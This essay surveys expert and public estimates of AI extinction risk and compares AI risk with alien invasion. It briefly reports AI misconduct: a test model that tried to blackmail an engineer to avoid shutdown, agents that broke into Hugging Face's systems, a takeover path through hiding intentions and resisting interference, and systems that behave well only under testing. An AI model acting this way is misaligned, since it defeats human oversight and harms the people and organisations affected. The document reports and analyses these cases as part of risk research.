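Even a respondent that does no forecasting can produce the usual figure. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that language models produced an answer of 10% when given the 2023 question word for word. Such models have learned from huge amounts of text, which probably includes reports of the surveys. Some of the researchers may likewise be repeating a figure they have often heard from colleagues.

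### Who answers, and who counts as an expert

AI Impacts has close ties to people who worry about existential risk, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea. One complaint is that the question may make people think of extinction. Another is that people who already think about it may be more likely to take part.

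Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, has a good answer to the complaint about who takes part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* she explains that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and that the group paid people to respond so that it would not hear only from enthusiasts. About 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, which would be unlikely if talk of extinction had put many of them off. Half of them had rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

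Her best evidence comes from researchers who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people, including some who could not remember thinking about it at all. Their median estimate was also 5 per cent, so campaigners cannot have produced the result by filling in the survey in large numbers.

But this makes the number weaker as evidence of expert judgement. If people who have barely considered a question give the same answer as everyone else, their training in AI may have had little to do with it. An expert in neural networks for image recognition knows a lot about how current systems fail, which is relevant to whether a much more capable system would escape control. But judging that also requires knowledge of computer security, military planning and how companies behave under pressure, which few machine learning conference papers require.

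Other groups of experts have their own biases. People who work full time on preventing AI catastrophe have studied the arguments most closely, but many took the job because they were already convinced of the danger. Kestin and Soares point out that career choice could also bias estimates downward, since people who think AI is likely to end in disaster might not choose to build it. The latest AI Impacts survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies, who see the newest systems first, because those companies now publish less at the conferences used to find participants.

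### Specialists against superforecasters

Superforecasters are people selected for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 of them and 80 specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams and tried to change each other's minds, with prizes for good forecasts and good arguments. These are the median forecasts for AI.

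| By 2100 | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The specialists thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and months of argument between the two well-informed groups hardly changed their estimates. The gap was smaller on questions about nuclear war, so the superforecasters were not equally sceptical of every alarming prediction.

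The superforecasters earned their record on questions about elections, wars and prices over the next year or two, so it may not carry over to human extinction, on which nobody has a record. The institute has since checked the forecasts that had come due by 2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at roughly 2 per cent, and the specialists had put it at about 9 per cent.

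This is a reason to doubt the superforecasters' low estimates, since a person who expects slow progress will expect less danger this century. It does not prove the specialists right, because they also thought the result unlikely, and a machine that can win a mathematics competition is not necessarily closer to killing people.

Since then the institute has set up a standing panel, which asks AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions and scores them as the dates pass. According to Insider.gr's Greek report of a Bloomberg article, in late spring 2026 the panel considered the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population. That threshold, also used in the 2022 tournament, amounts to more than 800 million deaths. Humanity could recover from such a loss, so the answers are not estimates of existential risk. Bloomberg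 considers the panel the best available attempt to answer whether AI will kill us all, and concludes that it probably won't, but that the odds remain worryingly high.

### The numbers of September 2026

Most of the probabilities that reached the public in the autumn of 2026 came from individuals. Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's safety research teams, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him correctly, but its opening summary gives the period as "this decade", which would leave little more than three years. The summary also attributes the estimate to Anthropic's safety researchers in general.

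*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two other estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent, without specifying a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These estimates are not enough to rank the three people by how worried they are, since Williams might give a much lower overall number than Irving if he expects governments to act.

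Irving was speaking in a series of filmed interviews with current and former employees of the largest AI companies, made by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. In the same series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10 per cent, which he called absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found people through its own contacts, that safety staff are overrepresented, and that people with something to say were most likely to take part. Palisade admits all this. The interviews show that some insiders are very worried, but not how many of their colleagues agree.

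One small survey dates from after the break-in. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30 per cent found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. Respondents could find this plausible without expecting it to happen. Of those surveyed, 48.5 per cent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long term and 29 per cent expected it to be bad. The percentages are only a rough indication, because the sample was small and there is little information about how Cybernews chose it.

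### A question without a probability

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) ran a survey in June and July 2024 that asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" People answered in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories by hand.

Only 3.4 per cent of the answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common concern (10.6 per cent), followed by other misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 per cent). One respondent said the problem was not the computers from *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* but people using much stupider AI for their own benefit. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, calls the result a corrective to media hype.

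The result suggests that few AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but the figure depends on how the team grouped the answers. Another 4.0 per cent worried about keeping AI aligned with human values or under control, and 1.0 per cent about humans losing their power to act. Including these answers would raise the total to as much as 8.4 per cent, or less if some answers fell into more than one category. Misuse would still be a much more common concern, because a similarly broad grouping of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use covers nearly a quarter of respondents.

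The 3 per cent figure is also consistent with the 10 per cent median. A researcher may think there is a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe some day and still worry most about fake videos, which already exist. Many American voters made a similar distinction in The Argument's poll.

O'Donovan and colleagues go further and criticise any survey that asks for probabilities. They say that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special access to the future, and that its questions hide the diversity and uncertainty in the field. The criticism about special access is fair, for the reasons already given. But the answers to AI Impacts show wide disagreement. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers in the latest survey gave 1 per cent or less, while another quarter gave 25 per cent or more. An open question about people's single greatest worry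 is a better way to learn their priorities, but it doesn't show how likely they think their second or third worry is.

AI Impacts has criticised the UCL survey in return, partly because only 4 per cent of the people invited ended up in the results. The UCL paper reports a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the survey. The team invited 99,516 authors, of whom 7,595 started the survey and 4,260 completed it in a usable form. Even the higher rate is below the 10 and 15 per cent of the last two AI Impacts surveys, so the UCL results may be at least as vulnerable to bias in who chose to reply.

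AI Impacts asked researchers to rate how concerning various outcomes were over the next thirty years, and the resulting order was much like UCL's. Eighty-three per cent thought AI spreading false information warranted substantial or extreme concern, compared with 77 per cent for large-scale manipulation of public opinion and 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. The two surveys come from rival camps, but both found that most researchers worry more about what people will do with AI than about AI acting by itself.

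### Where the public differs

Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American AI experts and 5,410 other American adults between August and October 2024 and published the comparison in April 2025. It recruited the experts from people who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them.

| | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
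| Are more excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Are very concerned about AI giving people inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Worry more that the government will regulate AI too little than too much | 56% | 58% |

The two groups agree almost exactly about misinformation and regulation, but disagree about what AI will do for them. O'Donovan and colleagues found the same when they compared their results with a British government survey. Researchers and the public both chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime as the three leading harms. But 36 per cent of the British public thought AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, compared with under 1 per cent of the researchers. The researchers came from 92 countries, so the comparison isn't precise, but those who worked in Britain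 gave similar answers to the rest.

The public's pessimism could come from films, or from a reasonable belief about who will benefit. An AI researcher with a good salary and rare skills can expect to do well from AI, while a translator or a call centre worker may not. An expert's prediction that AI will be good for the country could be right on average without reassuring those workers.

A German study in AI & Society (2026) compared how the public and experts weigh risks and benefits. Philipp Brauner and his colleagues showed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts 71 short scenarios, on subjects from health care and art to warfare. Participants rated how likely, risky and useful each scenario was, and how good or bad it was overall. The experts thought the scenarios more likely, more useful and less risky. Risk counted for about half as much as benefit in the public's overall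 judgement, and about a third as much in the experts'.

Whether the public's view is distorted depends on why it differs from the experts' view. If a layperson and an expert disagree about how likely a scenario is, at least one of them is wrong. If they agree on the facts but the layperson cares more about the risk, neither has made an error, and teaching the layperson more about AI probably would not close the gap.

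The public does not appear to overestimate what AI can do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the public expected less progress than the experts on 71 per cent of the questions. For example, the experts expected generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10 per cent. This fits poorly with the theory that films shape people's expectations, because machines in films are usually far more capable than real ones.

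Few studies have asked both experts and the public for the probability of extinction, so we have to compare separate surveys. Before reading or watching the warnings in the Existential Risk Observatory's study, American and Dutch participants put the probability of extinction by AI within a century at 13.5 per cent on average. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an average of 14.4 per cent over the same period, but their question covered extinction or severe disempowerment, which should be more likely than extinction alone. The samples and questions differ too much for the similarity to mean much, but it doesn't support the common view that the public is more frightened than experts.

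Experts may be conflicted about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard. About 41 per cent of the scientists saw a lot of both risk and benefit in AI, compared with 21 per cent of the public. The public was more likely to be sceptical or to have no clear view.

### Do these probabilities mean anything?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do, but AI has never wiped out a species that built it. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers do when they use the laws of physics to predict an asteroid's path, but no comparable theory predicts what companies, governments and future machines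 will do. The third is personal judgement, but other people have little reason to accept a number based on that alone.

A defender might answer that some people have proved their judgement on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the usual ways of scoring forecasters barely register mistakes about rare events. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, where 1 means that the event occurred and 0 that it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a chance of one in ten and another gives it one in a thousand, and it does not happen. Their scores are

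(0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 and (0.001 − 0)² = 0.000001.

One forecaster thought the disaster a hundred times more likely than the other did, yet their scores differ by only about 0.01. On an ordinary question, giving 65 per cent instead of 60 to something that then happens improves a forecaster's score by nearly four times as much. So a person could exaggerate every remote danger a hundredfold and still have an excellent record if they were slightly better than others at predicting ordinary events such as elections. Someone who dismissed every remote danger would score just as well until one of those dangers occurred.

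The argument is a strong reason not to treat 5 per cent, or 0.38 per cent, as a measurement, but a weaker reason not to use such numbers at all. Grace defends her surveys in two ways. First, people used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, which would be a good reason to relax if it were true. The surveys have shown that it is false, and for that purpose the estimates only have to be sincere, not accurate. Second, she points out that a government can't avoid guessing. If it lets companies build a technology as fast as they like, it is betting that the technology is safe enough, whether or not anybody writes down a probability.

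Grace agrees that the estimates are rough and says they should prompt more careful study of the problem, which is often better than acting on the exact figures. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense whether the risk turns out to be high or low, and they do not want governments to ignore AI. The two sides are closer than the essay's title suggests, and their remaining disagreement is mostly about how politicians will respond to a figure like "10 per cent".

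Hanania draws a gloomier conclusion from the spread of answers. He argues that outsiders can usually trust a consensus of experts, but that here there isn't one. He is right that researchers don't agree on a number. But half of them put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten or more, so they don't agree that the danger is imaginary either. An outsider who is certain that it is imaginary has to explain what those researchers have missed.

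One of his readers also noted that some low estimates may already assume that governments will regulate AI or ban the most dangerous systems. A politician who cited those estimates as a reason not to regulate would be arguing against the regulation they depend on. Surveys could avoid this problem by asking for two estimates, one assuming strong regulation and one without it. Kestin and Soares partly did this at Harvard by telling the audience to assume that companies would carry on largely unimpeded.

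### No such number for aliens

The nearest equivalent for aliens is a set of surveys that the philosopher Peter Vickers and his colleagues ran between February and June 2024 and published in Nature Astronomy in 2025. They asked 521 astrobiologists, who study the possibility of life beyond Earth, whether such life probably exists. Almost 87 per cent agreed that at least simple life does, about 67 per cent that complex life does, and 58 per cent that intelligent life does. Among 534 scientists from other fields, 88 per cent agreed about simple life, so the astrobiologists were not just defending the importance of their own subject.

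The public's answers are similar to the astrobiologists'. In June 2026, 63 per cent of Americans told CBS News that intelligent life exists on other planets. Most astrobiologists would disagree, though, with people who think that aliens have already visited Earth.

The astrobiologists' belief that life exists elsewhere is not an estimate of danger. They would be right if there were life on any one of the enormous number of other planets in the universe, even if it were only bacteria billions of light years away. An attack would also require a civilization that could find and harm us, and someone can believe in distant life without believing that such a civilization exists.

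No published survey appears to have asked specialists for the probability of a hostile encounter with aliens. Caballero and Lacki each made a calculation, but they worked from their own assumptions, and two authors can't stand in for a panel of experts. Without an expert estimate for comparison, nobody can use expert opinion to judge whether the 25 per cent of Americans who told YouGov they were concerned about an alien invasion were worrying too much. Nor does the lack of an estimate show that experts think the chance is zero, or that they have studied the risk and found nothing to fear. A critic of the public's concern has to argue from the distances between stars and the lack of any confirmed visit, which are good arguments but don't produce a percentage.

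A survey could ask experts to estimate the risk from hostile aliens, but it is hard to know which experts to ask. Astrobiologists mostly study chemistry, planets and microbes, and have no special knowledge of what a civilization a million years older than ours would want. Their answers about motives would probably resemble AI researchers' answers about extinction, with the added problem that they have no early version of such a civilization to study. They could say more about the chance of any contact by 2100, which would be worth asking about because the chance of a hostile encounter by then cannot be higher.

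## Is preparing for hostile AI like preparing for an alien invasion?

Governments do not prepare for an alien invasion as they do for a pandemic. In June 2023 Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argued that they should treat the risk of extinction by AI like the risk of an alien invasion. Her essay, *Preparing for an AI Apocalypse*, responded to the *Statement on AI Risk*, which had called for extinction by AI to be given the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war.

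### The argument in steps

Omaar thought the statement would be hard to refute directly, because something can be possible without being probable. She therefore applied its reasoning to another subject, roughly as follows.

1. Many astronomers think that intelligent aliens may exist.
2. Eminent scientists have warned that meeting them could be the end of us. Hawking, for example, imagined nomads "looking to conquer and colonize whatever planets they could reach".
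3. Governments nevertheless give defence against aliens no priority, and they are right.
4. The case for prioritizing extinction by AI has the same support: experts who think superintelligent machines are possible, and eminent people who warn about them.
5. Governments should therefore not prioritize extinction by AI either.

The alien comparison is a fair way to test an argument about AI risk. If the same reasoning would justify planetary defences against aliens, something is missing from it. Omaar shows that a danger is not a global priority just because it is possible and famous people warn about it, and the one-sentence statement offered little more than that.

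But her argument works only if AI and aliens don't differ in any other way. Governments have good reasons to neglect alien invasion: nobody has found any aliens, the distances are enormous, and we could do very little about an attack. If these reasons justify the neglect, we have to ask whether they also apply to AI.

Omaar also concludes that policymakers should not "pump the brakes" on AI, but the statement asked only for priority, which a government could give by paying for safety research. As a parallel, she notes that nations have not stopped exploring space or restricted spacecraft. The parallel is loose because spacecraft do not create aliens in the way that AI research creates AI. A closer one would be sending messages to the stars, since that might itself bring about the danger. Governments do not restrict that either, but scientists disagree about whether they should.

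### Where the two threats differ

| | Hostile AI | Hostile aliens |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent exist? | Only in much less capable forms | Nobody has found one |
| Is anyone building it? | Several companies are trying | No |
| Are there early signs? | Agents have broken into other organisations' computers | Some sightings remain unexplained |
| How soon could it matter? | Perhaps within years or decades | Perhaps in hundreds of millions of years |
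| Do specialists take it seriously? | Many do, and many do not | A few have written about it |
| Can anyone do anything? | Test, regulate or delay the systems | Avoid sending messages, and little else |

Nobody has built a superintelligent machine, so in that respect both threats are hypothetical. Most astrobiologists think intelligent life exists somewhere, but they are much harder to persuade that anyone has found life of any kind. *Does a distant alien world harbor promising signs of life?* (2026) reports a poll of nearly 500 scientists about K2-18b, a distant planet that had made excited headlines because of its atmosphere. Fewer than 7 per cent of the astrobiologists polled believed it had shown signs of life.

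The largest difference is that people are trying to build the AI, while nobody is spending money to bring an alien fleet here. In his written statement to a US Senate forum, Russell (2023) said that the field's stated goal since its earliest days has been machines at least as capable as humans in every relevant way. He cited an estimate that eight organisations raised 20 billion dollars for this purpose in the first three months of 2023, about ten times the budget of the US National Science Foundation over the same period. In the spring of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI published a 13-page policy paper on superintelligence, which it thought would require something like a New Deal. None of this shows that the companies will succeed, since people have also spent decades and billions on fusion power.

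We also have better evidence about what a hostile AI might do than any UFO sighting has given us about aliens. Omaar could not have known about the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened three years after she wrote. In a July 2025 interview, Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, Hinton described a language model that tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being switched off. The engineer was fictional and the model's developer had set up the situation as a test, so it shows what a model may do under pressure, not how assistants behave in ordinary use.

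Hostile AI and an alien invasion differ greatly in how soon they might happen. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models civilizations that spread quickly, last a long time and visibly change the regions they occupy. It estimates how often such civilizations arise, how fast they expand, and how steeply their numbers grow as the universe ages. In the model, humanity's descendants could meet such a civilization about 200 million to 2 billion years from now. Civilizations that stay at home might be closer, but the model suggests that very few are.

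Hinton expects superintelligence within 5 to 20 years. He could easily be wrong. In 2016 he predicted that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years, and he now says he was off by a factor of about three. But even if superintelligence took ten times as long as his upper figure, it would arrive in 200 years, while the earliest meeting with aliens in Hanson's model is a million times further away.

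Specialists in AI disagree sharply about the risk. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, which the computer scientist gave to the same Senate forum, refers to "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe", while about half of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave a probability of catastrophe of at least 10 per cent. There are only scattered papers on the risk from aliens. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, Turchin calls the risks from invasion and from sending messages minuscule, and worries more about a harmful message that humans might receive. The economist Wim Naudé argues instead, in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), that people have neglected the threat from alien machines.

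Finally, governments can act on AI. Russell wants developers to prove that a system is safe before they release it, as makers of aircraft and medicines have to. He would start with plainly unacceptable behaviour, such as a system copying itself or breaking into other computers, and would take any system that did these things off the market. He admits that a system could pass all such tests and still be dangerous. But companies could also decline to build it, while no equivalent decision would stop an alien civilization from existing.

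These differences show that the two cases are not equally well supported, but they are not enough to rank AI with pandemics, because a danger can be much more pressing than an alien invasion and still not be very pressing.

### How would it happen?

Omaar also complained that the people who signed the statement gave "no evidence—or even explanation" of how the catastrophe would come about. This objection doesn't depend on the comparison with aliens. It is her best one, because a government can't prepare for a danger without some idea of the steps that lead to it.

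The complaint is a fair criticism of the statement, but not of the literature behind it. Omohundro published his argument about chess robots fifteen years earlier. Russell's account for the Senate begins with an objective that people have specified badly, which he compares to the wish of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. His early example is social media algorithms, which were meant to maximize clicks and learned to manipulate their users. A more intelligent system could go further in pursuit of its objective by acquiring resources, hiding its intentions and preventing people from interfering. It would not need a robot body, because software can already send email, buy things, order synthetic DNA and hire people. Hawking, whose warning about aliens Omaar quotes, also thought that the real risk from AI "isn't malice, but competence", according to the World Economic Forum's *These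 were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018).

So there is a causal path, but some of its steps have much better support than others. Researchers have seen systems pursue badly specified objectives and get round restrictions, but not acquire enough power to defeat every attempt to stop them. In the 2025 interview, the journalist Nicholas Thompson asked Hinton how today's AI, which Hinton called a "tiger cub", would devour everyone in the room. Hinton began by explaining that many copies of a neural network can learn from different data and share the results. That is a reason to expect machines to become very capable, but it does not explain how they would kill people.

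Six months after her essay, Omaar's *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) described three ways that advanced AI could hypothetically cause an existential catastrophe. A misaligned system might launch weapons by accident, terrorists might use AI to design a pathogen, or a country might be tempted to strike first if AI could find its enemy's hidden nuclear weapons. She still objected to apocalyptic language, but said that policymakers should try to understand the possible threats better. She cited a survey of AI safety and governance researchers, which its organisers had run because it was no longer clear which scenarios experts found most plausible.

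Her proposal borrowed from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). A new institute would define artificial general intelligence, develop tests for it, watch for its arrival and plan what to do next. It would have an easier job than astronomers because it would know which companies to watch, though the companies would take part only voluntarily. The plan's weakness is that AI may cause harm before it becomes generally intelligent. For example, no one had agreed that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were generally intelligent.

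### What can half a billion years without an invasion show?

If alien invasions were common, one should have happened by now. A critic of alien alarm can therefore use the absence of invasions to estimate how rare they must be.

Suppose hostile arrivals occur at random, at a constant average rate of *r* a year. The probability of having none in *T* years is then e^(−*rT*). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with none, we set this probability to 5 per cent:

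e^(−*rT*) = 0.05, so *r* = ln(20) ÷ *T* ≈ 3 ÷ *T*.

This is the 95 per cent upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of going this long without an arrival would have been less than 5 per cent.

Animals have lived on Earth for more than 500 million years, and there is no sign that anything from space has taken over the planet during that time. With *T* = 500 million,

3 ÷ 500,000,000 = 6 × 10⁻⁹ a year,

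or 6 in a billion. Over a century the bound is 6 in 10 million. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, because this is a ceiling and not an estimate.

The first problem with this calculation is that if invaders had sterilized Earth 300 million years ago, no one would be here to count the years. Bostrom raised the same problem about survival in general. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) pointed out that we could have survived even in a universe where most regions are sterilized every 10,000 years, if Earth has just been very lucky. The paper's list of possible causes includes a "hostile space-colonizing robot race", which combines the fears of AI and aliens.

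Tegmark and Bostrom got round the problem by looking at when Earth formed. If catastrophes were frequent, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster had time to strike. Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They calculated, at 95 per cent confidence, that the average time between sterilizing catastrophes in any one place must be more than 2.5 billion years, a rate below 4 in 10 billion a year. This limit is stricter than the one from the simple calculation, but it covers only disasters that permanently destroy all life on a planet. It would not rule out invaders who killed people and left other species alive.

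Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, tested how far luck could mislead us about natural dangers to our species. Suppose such dangers typically destroyed a species like ours within 1,000 years, and that developing science typically took a million years. The few lucky species that still developed science would have done it unusually fast, so their histories would be only about 1,000 years long. Human history is at least 200,000 years long. In this kind of model, luck changes the upper bound on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two. This doesn't hold if science always takes a fixed, long time to develop, because then every survivor has a long history however dangerous the world is.

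That exception matters more for the 500 million years, because intelligent observers may well need a very long time to evolve from the first animals. A cautious critic could count only the 200,000 years of our species. The bound then rises to 3 ÷ 200,000, or 1.5 in 100,000 a year, which is about 0.15 per cent a century. That is 2,500 times the bound from 500 million years.

The rate may also have changed. In Hanson's model, advanced life has to pass through several very unlikely stages, so the rate at which expanding civilizations appear rises steeply with time. With his middle estimate of six such stages, the chance that one has appeared by time *t* grows as *t*⁶, so the rate grows as *t*⁵. The universe is now 13.8 billion years old, and 500 million years ago it was 13.3 billion. The rate has therefore risen by a factor of

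(13.8 ÷ 13.3)⁵ ≈ 1.2,

or about a fifth. That hardly affects the danger over the next hundred years.

A sudden change would matter much more. For nearly all of the 500 million years, Earth had life but no radio. If aliens attack only planets that transmit, the relevant *T* is about 100 years, and the bound is 3 ÷ 100, or 3 per cent a year, which is too high to be much use. Even 100 years is too long for most stars, since a reply to a signal sent that long ago, travelling at the speed of light, could have reached us only from stars within 50 light years. The 500-million-year record applies if any civilization able to harm us could already detect life here, as METI's defenders argue, and would attack whether or not we used radio.

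### Why the method does not work for AI

The calculation gives no bound for AI, because superintelligent machines have existed for zero years and 3 cannot be divided by zero. Humans and other animals have long survived without such machines, but this is not evidence about whether they can live with them. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude dangers that arise only after someone invents a technology, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give artificial general intelligence as an example of a danger we should be careful not to dismiss.

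Nuclear weapons show how badly a long record of survival can mislead. Humans had survived for 200,000 years by 1962, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume that only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction. On that assumption, the risk of extinction from nuclear war that year would have been more than four times their most cautious upper limit for all natural causes combined. Nobody in 1900 could have discovered this danger by studying fossils.

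Omaar's Senate statement compares AI to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy Earth. It did not. But physicists could check the risk before switching on such machines, because cosmic rays have been producing similar collisions in nature for billions of years, at least a thousand times more often than accelerators do. Tegmark and Bostrom calculated that natural catastrophes happen at most once in a billion years. They divided that rate by a thousand and put the risk from accelerators at no more than one in a trillion a year.

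There is no such natural rehearsal for AI. The nearest thing would be machines that escaped the control of other civilizations and spread through space. Nobody has seen any, but that isn't evidence that AI is safe, because other civilizations may be extremely rare, or their machines may stay at home. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could also spread without producing anything our telescopes would detect, and that searches for alien objects closer to Earth have barely begun.

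Without a bound on the risk from AI, anyone who thinks the risk is low has to argue from how the systems work and how people control them, though the lack of a bound does not make the risk high.

### Aliens as a reason to worry

Several people who fear AI use aliens to reach the opposite conclusion from Omaar. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell imagined a superior alien civilization emailing humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. According to Time, humanity automatically replies that it is "currently out of office" and will respond when it returns.

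The joke is a good argument for preparing early. If such a message arrived, nobody would wait to learn whether the aliens were friendly before starting to prepare, and 30 years would not seem long. Omaar and Russell can use the same comparison to support opposite policies because her aliens only might exist, while his have said when they will arrive. But many sceptics doubt that anyone will build superintelligent AI, so they have no reason to accept a story in which its arrival is certain.

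Hinton's version assumes even more. He told The Spectator that the aliens had already landed, and he has also said that we should be as concerned as if we had spotted an invasion fleet through a telescope, according to keenon's podcast summary, *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'*. A fleet on its way here would be a nearly certain danger with an obvious purpose, which is much more definite than Hinton's own estimate. He puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, by which he says he means that nobody has a clue.

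The historian Yuval Noah Harari leaves the aliens' motives open. He told an audience in London that people would be terrified to hear that an alien species would arrive in five years and take control of the world, even if it was nice and cured cancer. Taylor (2023), in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*, reports that he thought we were already in this situation, except that the threat was coming from California. In a later interview, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari called AI an alien agent rather than a tool. The comparison shows that people could lose control of their future without anyone attacking them. It is also a useful reminder that a machine can talk like a person without thinking like one. As Russell told the Senate, engineers can examine every part of a large neural network and still not understand how it works.

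In other ways the word "alien" is misleading. Aliens would have a history separate from ours, whereas language models learn from human writing, and Russell worries that they may pick up human goals from it. The psychologist in Quillette preferred to compare AI to dogs. But breeders could see whether a puppy bit people before they bred from it, whereas a capable system may behave well only while someone is testing it. Hinton's comparison to a tiger cub is perhaps the best of these, because people raise the cub themselves and can see that it is friendly now, but don't know what it will do when it is stronger than they are.

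AI systems also come from competing companies, run as many separate copies, and don't necessarily side with one another, whereas the comparison to an alien species suggests a single group with a common interest in defeating humans. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did cooperate, but they were all trying to pass the same test.

We don't know whether any of these images makes people more afraid. In Young and Carpenter's experiment, the phrase "killer robots" did not increase opposition to autonomous weapons, so "alien" may not have much effect either. The comparison could still affect what people think they can do, because nobody on Earth would decide whether aliens invade, whereas companies decide to build AI. Harari himself went on to suggest taxing those companies' investments and forbidding machines to pass as humans, measures that wouldn't help against an alien invasion.

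## When an uncertain threat deserves priority

In Russell's story, aliens email to say when they are coming, so deciding whether to prepare requires no theory. The decision is harder when a threat may never arrive. A government that waits for proof may act too late, but it cannot afford to act on every warning.

### The worse the failure, the lower the bar

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thinks people forget this rule when they discuss AI because it has no slogan like "correlation is not causation", and he offers his title as one.

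His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had made the seals in a booster rocket fail. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier, and on the day before the launch they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. After a NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

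The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure meant that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The seals had eroded on earlier flights, and officials took the safe return of those flights as evidence that the erosion didn't matter. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, or about one in 68 flights, so the engineers' estimate was much closer.

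An AI catastrophe could kill eight billion people rather than seven people, so Price suggests a stricter safety standard, that of commercial aviation. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly one in 10 million per flight. He treats this as a very crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept from AI that could wipe out humanity. The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by AI before 2100, 0.38 per cent, is 38,000 times that limit.

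The comparison is inexact because aviation risk is measured per flight, and AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. If the limit applied to each new system, and companies released 100 systems a year, it would allow a total risk of one in a thousand over a century. The superforecasters' estimate would still be almost four times that, so Price's point would hold, but by a much smaller margin.

Price also makes the evidence in the two cases sound more alike than it was. He says the engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on, which is true of the shuttle itself, but Feynman cites records of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed. Those records were enough to show that the managers' number was wildly unrealistic. No comparable record exists for superintelligent machines, so neither an alarmed researcher nor a calm one can be proved wrong in the same way.

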